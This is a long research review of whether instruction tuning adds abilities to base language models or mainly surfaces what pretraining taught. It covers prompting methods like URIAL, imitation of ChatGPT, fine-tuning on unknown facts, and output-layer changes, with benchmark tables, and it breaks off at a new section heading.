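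Researchers can read similar percentages in opposite ways. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied the ranking test to reasoning and mathematics problems, after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning. After one of the two kinds of training, 78.9% of positions were unshifted and 5.5% shifted, almost the same as in the chat models. Lin and colleagues took 77.7% as a sign that tuning changes little, whereas *The Imitation Game* describes its own figure as "only 78.9%".

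### A prompt instead of training

If the base model mainly lacks a good start to its answer, a prompt might supply one. Lin and colleagues therefore built URIAL, a fixed prompt placed before every user's question, with no change to the model's weights. It begins with a system prompt that describes in general terms how a helpful, honest and harmless assistant should behave. It then gives three example questions with answers. The questions are about types of renewable energy, a detective who wants a confession without violating the suspect's rights, and a user who wants to torture a friend for stealing money. The answers acknowledge the user, usually list numbered points, and end with a short summary. The whole prompt is 1,011 tokens long.

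The researchers tested URIAL on 1,000 instructions. GPT-4 rated the answers to 800 ordinary ones for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT rated the answers to 200 harmful ones for safety. The table gives the average of all six ratings, each out of 5.

| Base model | Question only | With URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | not given | 4.63 | 4.44 |
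| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

URIAL did slightly better than the developers' own tuning for two of the models and slightly worse for Llama-2-7B, almost entirely because it scored lower on safety. Averaged over the other five qualities, Llama-2-7B scored 4.34 with URIAL and 4.36 with the developers' tuning. A longer prompt with eight examples nearly closed the safety gap but slightly lowered the other scores.

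The style of the examples mattered a great deal. When Lin and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B ordinary examples with plain, brief answers, it scored only 3.18. This fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, according to which style is what the base model lacks. But the researchers modelled URIAL's answers on those of ChatGPT and GPT-4, took the system prompt from Llama-2-Chat, and used GPT-4 as the main judge, which may have favoured answers that resembled its own. Human judges agreed with the GPT ratings in about 88% of pairwise comparisons, so this bias is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but people may like the same style for reasons unrelated to ability.

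The borrowed style also limits what URIAL can show about the need for tuning. OpenAI and others had used human feedback to learn which answers people like, and URIAL copied the resulting style into its prompt. A base model can evidently produce such answers without any change to its weights. But the three examples in the prompt contain information that came from tuning other models, so URIAL doesn't show that anyone could have built a good assistant without RLHF.

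Lin and colleagues don't recommend URIAL as a general replacement for tuning, which they accept may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and agents that act in an environment. The open models in their test, including those using URIAL, were clearly weaker than OpenAI's on coding and mathematics but came close on most other kinds of request.

### Newer models and follow-up questions

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL on more base models and used a more established test, MT-Bench. In MT-Bench, a model answers a question and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores each answer out of 10. OpenAI also gave them access to the base version of GPT-4, which is not publicly available. The table shows some of their results.

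| Model | First answer, URIAL | First answer, tuned | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.75 | 7.14 | 3.91 | 5.91 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.14 | 8.25 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

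On the first answer, URIAL beat the tuned version only for Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had already tested. *RIDE* (2025), which selects and restyles examples more systematically, also reports a base model beating its tuned version on three datasets, but that model was again Mistral-7B-v0.1. The original result therefore seems to hold for certain models from 2023, not for base models in general.

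Between the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, the tuned model's score for first answers rose from 7.37 to 8.96, while the base model's score with URIAL rose only from 7.61 to 7.71. If the newer base model was much better, URIAL brought out very little of the improvement. Llama 3's post-training may have added a lot, or URIAL may be a poor way to reach what a stronger base model can do, and these scores don't show which.

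Follow-up questions were harder for every untuned model. URIAL's examples are all single exchanges, so they don't show how a conversation continues. When Zhao and colleagues extended the three examples to two exchanges each, Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the tuned model's 7.73. The prompt was therefore responsible for part of what looked like a missing ability.

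Another part of the gap came from decoding, the procedure that picks a token from the model's probabilities. Lin and colleagues had always taken the most probable token, with a penalty for tokens the model had already used. With these settings, the base model Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers with no examples, against 7.00 with URIAL and 8.06 for the tuned version. So this base model could already follow many instructions, as long as decoding avoided unlikely tokens and repetition. Changing the settings made little difference to the tuned model, which suggests that one effect of tuning is to make sensible tokens so probable that the settings hardly matter.

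To see whether a better prompt could close the rest of the gap, Zhao and colleagues added examples from SkillMix, a high-quality set of 4,000 instructions and answers. The scores for first answers levelled off after about 10 to 30 examples, even though Llama-3.1-8B's context window had room for more than 200. Choosing the examples carefully helped more. The researchers tried 100 candidates as a fourth example, kept the one that gave the best score, and then searched for a fifth and a sixth in the same way. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 6.95 to 7.81 and closed about two-thirds of its gap with the tuned version. However, they had chosen the examples to maximise this score, and the gains on a different test were less consistent.

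They also used the same SkillMix examples for prompting and for instruction tuning. On Mistral-7B-v0.2, the two methods gave nearly the same first-answer score with up to 50 examples, after which tuning kept improving. On Llama-3.1-8B, prompting did better with 3 to 30 examples, and tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 to match the best prompt. A few examples in a prompt can match thousands in a training set, which is hard to explain if those thousands teach the model most of what it needs. But the steady gains from tuning on Mistral suggest that the additional examples do teach the model something, and they contrast with the flat curve in *LIMA*.

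Tuning worked clearly better than prompting for follow-up questions. Adding examples to the tuning set improved the answers, while adding them to the prompt made the answers worse, eventually worse than with no prompt at all. Every tuning example was a single exchange, so the model had no conversations to imitate. Tuning therefore seems to have helped the model use something it had learned elsewhere, which prompting failed to do.

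### Getting the tuned model's content from the base model

A high score doesn't guarantee that the base model can produce the same content as the tuned one. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) directly compared the models' answers to open-ended questions on which people reasonably disagree. On questions about controversial topics, GPT-4 rated the helpfulness of Llama-2-7B at 2.21 out of 5 without a special prompt, 4.00 with URIAL and 4.78 after tuning. URIAL and the tuned model differed more in depth, scoring 3.18 and 4.48.

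The tuned model's answers were also longer, and one answer often covered points that the base model spread across several samples. Lake and colleagues found that the tuned model's answers left out little of the useful information in the base model's. They describe tuning as filtering out unhelpful material and combining the rest.

Lake and colleagues then tried to make the base model imitate the tuned one, using better examples in the prompt and rough hints about the content of the answer. The base model's answers came to resemble the tuned model's as closely as the tuned model's own answers resembled each other. They argue that a model can fairly be said to have a capacity if a prompt can consistently evoke it, and conclude that current tuning captures useful behaviour of the base model but does not extend it.

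The hints weaken this conclusion. If the base model needs hints about which points to include and the tuned model doesn't, tuning could have added the ability to select those points. The experiment better supports the narrower claim that the base model has the knowledge and fluency to write these answers.

### Training on answers alone, or on poems

A cleverly written prompt might supply the ability it is supposed to reveal. Hewitt and colleagues avoided this problem by training models without the obvious ingredient of instruction tuning. In one experiment, they removed the instructions from LIMA's 1,030 examples, including the 30 conversations, and trained base models on the responses alone, so the data didn't show which answer belongs to which request. For instance, they would remove *Give me a recipe for tiramisu* and keep only the recipe.

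The researchers trained Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, an earlier model from the developers of Olmo 3, on responses alone. They compared each with the same base model after ordinary instruction tuning on the same data. An automated judge chose the better of two answers, with a correction for length, so a 50% win rate would mean the two models were equally good. Training on responses raised the win rate from 2.4% to 43.3% for Llama and from 4.7% to 43.7% for OLMo. Including instructions in the training data clearly helped, but the models could follow instructions nearly as well without them.

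Zhao and colleagues found something similar with prompts. Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.94 when prompted with URIAL's three answers without their questions, almost as high as the 6.99 it scored with the complete examples. With only the questions, it scored 5.90, which was worse than with no examples. The model seems to need examples of what answers look like. But pairing each answer with the wrong question lowered the score further, to 5.04.

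How can a model learn to follow instructions from data that has none? Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the base model already associates instructions with suitable responses, but finds some other kind of text more probable than any of them. To check, they took an instruction, its proper response and the response to a different instruction, and tested whether

*p*(proper response | instruction) > *p*(other response | instruction).

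The Llama base model gave the proper response a higher probability than a response to a different instruction 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% after instruction tuning. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. By this measure, tuning didn't improve the models' ability to match responses to instructions. The test is easy, because a model could often pass just by matching topics, such as pairing a request about tiramisu with a cake recipe rather than a cover letter. The results still support the idea that training on responses makes answers in general more probable, and that the base model can then select one on the right topic.

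The next experiment also removed the good general answers from the training data. Hewitt and colleagues trained the same base models on a single narrow task, using 374 to 1,000 examples, and then compared their answers to everyday requests with those of the model with ordinary instruction tuning.

| Training data | Win rate, Llama-2-7B | Win rate, OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
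| Mathematics word problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

When asked how the US states got their names, a model trained only on poems replied in ordinary prose about geographical features and early settlers. The model trained on mathematics problems also answered such questions normally, but it tended to end with four hash signs and a number, like the solutions in its training data. It used the full mathematical style mainly for requests that resembled its training problems. Models trained on chess were the exception and replied to nearly everything with a chess game.

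Training on poems supplied neither knowledge about the names of states nor examples of explaining them, so this experiment is some of the clearest evidence that tuning surfaces what pretraining taught. However, the poetry-trained models lost more than three-quarters of their comparisons, and their opponent was a small model tuned on only about a thousand examples. The training brought out a basic tendency to answer the question, but the answers were well short of the quality of a commercial assistant's.

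Hewitt and colleagues then asked how simple the necessary change could be, and replaced training with three handwritten rules. The first makes the token that ends the answer gradually more probable as the answer gets longer. The second raises or lowers the probability of 15 particular tokens, for example to stop the model from repeating formatting marks or starting a needless refusal with "I". The third penalises any token that the answer already contains. For each candidate token *w* after the text *x*, the combined model multiplies the base model's probability by that of the rules:

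*p*(*w* | *x*) = *p*_base(*w* | *x*) × *p*_rules(*w* | *x*) / *Z*(*x*),

where *Z*(*x*) rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With these rules, Llama-2-7B had a win rate of 24.4%, about the same as with the best single-task training. Removing any one rule reduced it to between 10.4% and 16.3%.

None of the rules contains a fact or refers to the content of the user's request. The researchers chose the 15 tokens and the strength of each rule by trial on a separate set of prompts, so the rules include a very small amount of human knowledge about what goes wrong. The rules also partly answer the chess objection. Choosing which tokens to change could in principle be complicated, but a crude rule that applies at every position is enough for basic instruction following. The win rate is only 24.4%, however, so doing better may require more complicated changes.

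*A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods that avoid tuning into those that act before, during or after the model writes its answer. URIAL acts before and the three rules act during. Methods that correct the answer afterward are harder to use as evidence about the base model, because whatever makes the correction may add an ability of its own.

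### Assistants in the pretraining text

All of these experiments use the base model to show what pretraining taught, so it matters what the pretraining text contained. If it included many instructions with good answers, the base model has in effect already had some instruction tuning, and Hewitt and colleagues point out that their results would then be less surprising. They couldn't rule this out for Llama-2-7B. Partly for that reason, they also tested OLMo-7B, whose developers had not deliberately included any instruction data. The results were similar, so deliberately added instruction data doesn't seem to explain them.

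Accidental inclusion of chatbot output in training data is harder to avoid, since people post that output online. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that it can't be ruled out for more recent base models such as Llama and Mistral. The paper therefore uses davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model, and compares it to "pre-nuclear steel", the uncontaminated metal made before the first atomic tests.

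The newest base model in these tests of untuned assistants is Llama 3.1, from 2024. Later models may respond better to a short prompt, especially if their mid-training included instruction data, as Olmo 3's did. That result would show that the base model had the ability, but not that it learned the ability from ordinary text. If the training data included answers from tuned chatbots, the base model would have learned partly from the post-training of earlier models.

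## Do tuned models become more able, or only more pleasing?

Much of the evidence that a small amount of tuning helps a lot comes from human or automated judges choosing between two answers. A model can win such a comparison with a better answer or just a more appealing one. Researchers can tell the difference on tasks that have right answers.

### A judge that preferred wrong answers

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tuned two versions of Meta's base model Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples each. They tuned one on LIMA's general examples of a helpful assistant and the other on training problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model has to give the total. The sample solution is a series of small questions with one-line answers,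 followed by four hash signs and the final number.

On the GSM8K test, the LIMA version solved 14.7% of the problems and the GSM8K version solved 46.5%. The researchers also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, pick the better answer to each problem, using the judging prompt from the LIMA study. It picked the LIMA version's answer 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K version's 0.24% of the time, or about three of the 1,319 problems.

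GPT-4o must have preferred a wrong answer to a correct one on at least 16% of the test, assuming it judged the same answers that the researchers scored. The gap in accuracy means that the GSM8K version was right and the LIMA version wrong on at least 31.8% of the problems. GPT-4o had no preference on 14.2%, and the 16% minimum holds even if only the GSM8K version solved all of those. GPT-4o probably favored the LIMA version's chatbot-style explanations over the GSM8K version's terse answers.

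Sometimes the preferred model is also the more accurate one. The researchers ran the same comparison on questions that need two facts, such as which government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The task-tuned version was more accurate, by 36% to 21%, and GPT-4o also preferred it, by 57% to 20%. A high preference score can therefore go with either higher or lower accuracy, so it is weak evidence of ability on tasks like these.

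### More examples and fewer errors

Raghavendra and colleagues then varied the number of training examples, from 100 up to 10,000 or more where the dataset was large enough. They tested models from the Llama and Mistral families on mathematics, two-step questions, coding and precise instructions. They report that accuracy follows a power law:

*P* = *a* × *D*^(1/*b*),

where *P* is accuracy in per cent, *D* is the number of examples, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted separately for each model and task. Under this formula, ten times as many examples always multiply accuracy by the same factor, 10^(1/*b*). For Llama-3 8B on GSM8K, *a* is 19.47 and *b* is 7.66, so the factor is about 1.35. The curve gives 36% accuracy after 100 examples, 48% after 1,000 and 62% after 7,500, roughly the whole training set.

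Both sides can cite this curve. Accuracy was still rising at 7,500 examples, which contradicts the idea that a small set is enough. But the first 100 examples bring the model to 36%, and the next 7,400 add only 26 points. The effect of more data also varies a lot by task. For the same model on coding, ten times the data multiplies accuracy by only 1.10. A formula with two free constants will fit a handful of points fairly easily.

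A model can score higher on a test if it has memorised the problems. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) checked for this by testing many models on GSM1k, a new set of similar problems, and found drops in accuracy of up to 8%. Raghavendra and colleagues also ran their tuned Llama-3 8B models on GSM1k and saw a similar rise in accuracy with more examples, so memorised test problems don't explain the gains.

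To find out what was improving, the researchers had GPT-4o check each wrong answer for errors of format, reasoning and, in mathematics, calculation. The expected format was worked steps followed by a final answer. Format errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that a model's capabilities do not come entirely from pretraining, because tuning either improves its reasoning or teaches it to apply its reasoning effectively.

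The error counts don't distinguish between those two possibilities. The researchers stress that total errors track reasoning errors closely, with an *r*² of 0.98 in mathematics, compared with 0.93 for format errors. But they compared only four levels of tuning, including no tuning. Once a model has learned the layout, nearly every remaining wrong answer will contain a mistake in reasoning or calculation, so we would expect a close match under either possibility.

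Larger models gained more from the same data. On the fitted curves, going from 100 to 7,500 GSM8K examples raises Llama-3 8B from 34% to 62% and the 70-billion-parameter version from 53% to 86%. (The researchers fitted the 8B model again here, so its numbers differ slightly from the earlier fit.) That is a gain of 28 points for the smaller model and 33 for the larger one, although the smaller model improves more relative to where it started. Raghavendra and colleagues take this as a sign that pretraining prepares a model to learn better in post-training.

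### What a prompt gets from the same models

All these scores come from tests without worked examples in the prompt. Raghavendra and colleagues chose this setup to isolate the effect of tuning, but it puts the base model at a disadvantage because, given only a question, it may not produce an answer. A fairer comparison would give the same base model a few solved problems in the prompt. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports such scores, and the table compares them with values from Raghavendra and colleagues' fitted curves.

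| GSM8K accuracy | Tuned on 1,000 examples | Tuned on 7,500 examples | Untuned, with solved problems in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 33% | 49% | 52.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 48% | 62% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 69% | 86% | 83.7% |

After tuning on 1,000 examples, all three models do worse than their untuned versions do with a good prompt. After tuning on the whole training set, two of them do slightly better. The comparison isn't exact, because Meta tested Llama 3.1, a later version of the same models, and the two teams ran their tests differently. But most of the improvement from tuning here looks like better access to an ability the base model already had.

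The base model in the opening experiment can solve more than half of the problems with a prompt, but it solved only 14.7% after LIMA tuning. The LIMA examples evidently either failed to bring out its mathematical ability or made it harder to reach. So the 32-point lead of the GSM8K version is mainly evidence that the choice of examples affects which abilities a tuned model shows.

Meta's own post-training improved Llama 3 8B well beyond what a prompt could do, raising its score from 57.2% to 84.5% on GSM8K and from 20.3% to 51.9% on MATH, a set of competition problems. These gains are much harder to attribute to format. They could still come from making an unreliable ability reliable, and some may come from a larger model, because Meta used its 405-billion-parameter model to improve the smaller ones during post-training.

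In another experiment, Meta added the GSM8K and MATH training problems to a late stage of pretraining and tested the models on held-out problems. The 8B model's scores rose by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH, while the large flagship model's scores barely changed. The flagship had little room to improve on GSM8K, but its base model scored only 53.8% on MATH. Meta concludes that the flagship already reasons well enough not to need training on task-specific examples. Tests of base models usually include solved problems in the prompt. If this one did, the prompts already showed the 8B model the format, and the training must have improved something else.

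### Does slow improvement mean that a skill was missing?

Raghavendra and colleagues assume that a model is still learning something new if it keeps improving with more examples. But a model could also improve steadily because tuning makes it more consistent at solving problems it could already solve sometimes.

Small gains in consistency on each step can produce large gains in accuracy on the whole problem. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will solve a five-step problem about 59% of the time. If tuning raises the rate for each step to 97%, the model will solve about 86% of such problems, even though it could already do every step before tuning.

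Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Common 7B Language Models Already Possess Strong Math Capabilities*, found a similar pattern in the older Llama-2 7B. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 26.7% with 940 training examples to 50.2% with 7,500. The researchers then had GPT-4 Turbo write new problems and solutions. With 960,000 of these, the model reached 82.6%, and accuracy had still not levelled off. But when the model could try each problem 256 times, the version tuned on 7,500 examples already solved 97.7% at least once, and more data hardly changed this. On MATH, it solved 72.0% within 256 tries and 7.9% on a single try.

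Li and colleagues conclude that the base model already had strong mathematical abilities and that more tuning made it more reliable. Their evidence is good on the effect of the large tuning sets but weaker on the base model, because the model that made the 256 attempts had already trained on thousands of solved problems. They justify using that model by citing earlier work that found tuning doesn't enhance capabilities, which is the point in dispute. Some of the correct answers may also have been lucky guesses, because the test checks only the final number.

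The shape of a tuning curve also depends on how researchers train and test the model. On Raghavendra and colleagues' curve, Llama-2 7B reaches about 21% on GSM8K after 7,500 examples, less than half of what Li and colleagues got from the same base model and a similar amount of data. Li and colleagues used a higher learning rate, which makes each training step change the weights more. Raghavendra and colleagues penalised repeated tokens while the model wrote its answer, which may lower arithmetic scores because solutions have to repeat numbers. If choices like these can double a score, a low or slowly rising curve is weak evidence of what the base model lacked.

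In Interconnects, Lambert cites Raghavendra and colleagues' paper and grants that post-training can teach new skills. But he adds that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new, and that it is often safer to assume the model encountered it in pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* objects more basically that critics of the hypothesis have exploited its undefined terms, such as "capabilities". Raghavendra and colleagues also test a stricter claim than LIMA's, that a model learns its knowledge "entirely" rather than "almost entirely" during pretraining.

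### Copying ChatGPT's answers

A year earlier, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) had found the same gap between preference and accuracy in models that imitate ChatGPT, in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. In early 2023, many developers were tuning small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some claimed to have nearly matched it. The team trained its own imitations from base models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, using up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, mostly conversations that users had posted online.

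About 70 crowd workers compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The researchers say the quality surprised them at first. But when they tested the copies on general knowledge, factual questions and coding, they found no improvement over the base models on any benchmark, and some scores fell.

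The copies had mostly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the untuned LLaMA model also used a list 13% of the time, and the copy with the most training did so 81% of the time. When asked the same questions again, ChatGPT itself used a list 83% of the time. The copies also adopted ChatGPT's authoritative tone. In one example, a user asked how one machine-learning method improves on another. The copy gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, just as ChatGPT did, but its explanation was completely wrong.

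Crowd workers without expert knowledge could easily miss errors like this. The researchers also excluded coding prompts, which crowd workers couldn't review reliably, so the human ratings did not cover one of the copies' weak areas. Using a strong model, GPT-4, as the judge did not solve the problem, because its ratings showed the same pattern.

More imitation data did little to improve the ratings, which soon levelled off, or the benchmark scores. A larger base model improved both. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that developers of open models should improve their base models instead of collecting more of ChatGPT's answers, and that tuning mainly trains a model to extract knowledge it already has. For broad abilities, this supports the view that tuning surfaces what pretraining taught. However, they used size as a stand-in for base model quality, and acknowledge that better pretraining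 data could also have helped.

Narrow imitation worked much better. The researchers had ChatGPT generate about 6,000 short factual questions and answers, similar to those in the Natural Questions benchmark, and tuned LLaMA on these instead.

| Natural Questions score | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17 | 20 |
| Tuned on ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Tuned on short factual questions | 22 | 27 |

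ChatGPT scored 31, so the targeted data closed more than half of the gap for the larger model. The 6,000 questions probably taught the model to answer this kind of question briefly and to use what it knew, rather than supplying many of the facts in the test. The drop after training on conversations may also be misleading, because the benchmark requires an exact match and a chatty answer can fail even if it contains the right name. Human judges can make the opposite error and overrate a model for its style.

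A small model may still be able to learn from a larger one, even though broad imitation failed. Gudibande and colleagues used only simple methods of collecting data and did not try RLHF. Developers now use reasoning traces for distillation, and these are far more targeted than a mixture of everyday conversations.

### Training on facts the model doesn't know

Gudibande and colleagues warned that imitating a better-informed model might teach a weaker one to guess: if the training answers contain facts the weaker model lacks, it learns to make confident claims without any basis. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024).

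They first had to establish what the model knew, so they asked it short questions about people, places and organisations. They asked each question with ten different prompts, each containing four solved examples. For each prompt they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, which gave 170 answers per question. If none of these was right, they classed the fact as unknown, and about 36% of the facts were. A fact was highly known if the most probable answer was right with every prompt, maybe known if it was right with only some prompts, and weakly known if only sampled answers were ever right.

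The researchers then tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions that were not in the training data. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data. By then it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones, and the unknown ones had barely lowered its test accuracy. After 50 passes it had memorised all the facts, and the larger the share of unknown ones, the worse it did on the test.

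A simple formula describes the pattern quite well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × *K* − 8.3 × *U*,

where *K* is the share of the training set that consists of known facts the model has learned to answer, and *U* is the same share for unknown facts. So learning known facts helped about as much as learning unknown ones hurt. The harm also spread to other kinds of question. Training on unknown facts about where places are, for instance, could make the model worse at naming the founder of a company.

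The damage was greatest when the training set contained only unknown facts. Accuracy fell from 37.5% at the best stopping point to 25.8% after full training, and from 95.6% to 55.8% on test questions that the base model had always answered correctly. The model had memorised the new facts and, in the process, become much worse at giving facts it had learned in pretraining.

These results support LIMA's claim that factual knowledge comes mostly from pretraining, but not the claim that tuning teaches only a format. Training only on highly known facts gave accuracy of 40.5%, while training only on maybe known facts gave 43.6%. Both datasets used the same question format and were about six times the size of LIMA's, so the model had plenty of examples of the format. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that tuning also affects how well a model uses what it knows. This is still a kind of surfacing of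 existing knowledge, but it depends on the content of the examples as well as their style.

Replacing the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know" removed most of the harm. The model then declined to answer about four in ten test questions and got 61.8% of the others right, and its accuracy on those did not fall with further training. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews later work that may help explain why. When a tuned model gets a question it can't answer, it tends to imitate the training answers to questions it couldn't answer at the time, making up an answer if those were confident and saying "I don't know" if they admitted ignorance. Newly learned names also become more probable in unrelated contexts, so the model may give them as answers to the wrong questions.

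Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, on short answers, and did not mix in other kinds of training data as a developer normally would. According to the 2025 paper, other research on this question has similar limits, since it has mostly used short questions and mixed different types of knowledge together. There is good evidence that adding facts by tuning is slow and risky, but it doesn't rule out a different procedure that could do it safely.

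### A hundred recent news events

Raghavendra and colleagues tested whether tuning helps a model apply new facts as well as recall them. They used 100 news events from after March 2023, the knowledge cutoff of Llama-3 8B. For each event they wrote a direct question and one that needs a further step, such as which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify (Miley Cyrus) and who that artist's father is. They compared the base model with a version first tuned to answer two-step questions using only older facts. Both models then received the new facts, either through further tuning or in the prompt.

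| Correct answers (%) | Direct question | Two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no new facts | 8 | 12 |
| Base model, tuned on the facts | 65 | 37 |
| Base model, fact in the prompt | 49 | 34 |
| Reasoning-tuned, no new facts | 32 | 27 |
| Reasoning-tuned, then tuned on the facts | 81 | 55 |
| Reasoning-tuned, fact in the prompt | 86 | 71 |

Tuning clearly can add facts. The scores on direct questions are inflated, because the models had trained on those same questions and answers. But the two-step questions were new, and scores on them rose too.

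Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that tuning a model for reasoning makes it better at absorbing and using new knowledge, but their results hardly support this for facts added by tuning. On two-step questions, the base model gained 25 points from the new facts and the reasoning-tuned model gained 28, a difference of three questions out of 100. The reasoning-tuned model finished higher mainly because it started higher. It was already 24 points ahead on direct questions before either model received any new facts, which suggests that it was better at guessing or at using what it had already learned.

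The case is stronger when the fact is in the prompt. The reasoning-tuned model then gained 44 points on two-step questions, while the base model gained only 22. Part of this gap still reflects the base model's trouble answering at all, since it got only 49% of direct questions right with the relevant fact in the prompt. Tuning it on LIMA's general examples, without training on two-step questions, raised its two-step score with the fact in the prompt from 34% to 48%. The reasoning-tuned model scored 71%, so practice with two-step questions seems to have done more than teach the model to respond. The reasoning-tuned model also did better with the facts in the prompt than after training on them, while the base model did better after training, though by only three points on two-step questions. Supplying facts in the prompt doesn't change the weights, so it avoids the damage to older knowledge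 that Gekhman and colleagues found.

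## What could it mean that an ability is already in the base model?

Much of the disagreement so far depends on what it means for a base model to have an ability, and the two simplest definitions fail.

The fact that a base model can produce the right output doesn't show that pretraining taught it an ability, because an untrained network can produce that output too. A language model gives almost every string of tokens a nonzero probability, even when its weights are random, so by this standard an untrained network would have every ability. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would produce a particular five-token answer about once in 10^25 attempts.

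It is too strict to say that a model has an ability only if it does the task when asked. A model that fails may only have misread the request, as GPT-3 seems to have done when asked for a story in French. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a latent ability can look just like an absent one if researchers compare only behaviour.

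A workable definition therefore has to allow the model some help but limit that help. Some researchers limit the number of attempts, as in the repeated-sampling tests of reinforcement learning. Others limit which part of the model may change, or how much information the help may contain.

### Changing only the output layer

To pick the next token, a language model passes the text so far through a stack of layers, which turn it into a long list of numbers called the hidden state, *h*. The output layer then multiplies *h* by a matrix, *W*, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) count knowledge as superficial if a change to *W* alone can supply it. Such a change can make an answer more likely to begin with "To" than with a heading, but it can't affect how the earlier layers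 relate the words of a question to each other.

The researchers added an adjustable matrix, Δ*W*, to the output layer of Llama-2 base models, so that the scores became (*W* + Δ*W*)*h*. They trained only Δ*W*, to make the base model's next-token probabilities match those of Meta's tuned version. They used those probabilities as the target, rather than new examples, so that Δ*W* would capture only what tuning had changed.

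| Test | 7B base | 7B, new output layer | 7B tuned | 13B base | 13B, new output layer | 13B tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, solved | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 34% | 66% | 68% | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| Toxicity score | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Harmfulness score | 3.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.34 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On toxic and harmful prompts, the new output layer matched full tuning. By the researchers' count, it accounted for an average of 58% of full tuning's improvement on GSM8K and 78% on TruthfulQA. Chen and colleagues conclude that tuning is not entirely superficial, and they link the remaining gap to reasoning and the use of context. The evidence for this is clearer in mathematics than on TruthfulQA, where the smaller model came within two points of full tuning and only the larger one fell well short.

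The safety result makes sense if refusing depends mostly on how an answer begins. The base and tuned models differed most in the first ten or so tokens, and the new output layer removed nearly all of that difference. It was less successful later in the answer. Refusing a request whose harmful purpose the model has to work out from context might therefore take more than a new output layer.

A word problem from the study illustrates what the change to the output layer could do. A customer buys three dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 and six dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model added the three prices and got $203. With the new output layer, it correctly worked out the three subtotals of $204, $160 and $330, but gave the total as $894 instead of $694. The tuned model got the total right. So a change that can only alter the output's style was enough to bring out most of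 the method, presumably because an answer that begins "To find the total cost" tends to continue with worked steps.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* objects that there is no reason to restrict superficial knowledge to what a linear layer can read from the hidden state. Worked examples in a prompt change the hidden state without changing any weights, so they may bring out an ability that no change to *W* could. Under the output-layer definition, that ability could count as deep even though the base model already has it.

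Training can also change a network's middle layers without adding knowledge. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) tracked small instruction-tuned models as they were trained on Tic-Tac-Toe with reinforcement learning. The training neither added nor removed information about the seven candidate concepts the researchers looked for, but it changed which features dominated in the middle layers. The models may have learned concepts outside those seven.

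The output layer also has many weights, about 131 million in Llama-2-7B, which is enough to encode much more than a change of style.

### Measuring an ability by the length of a program

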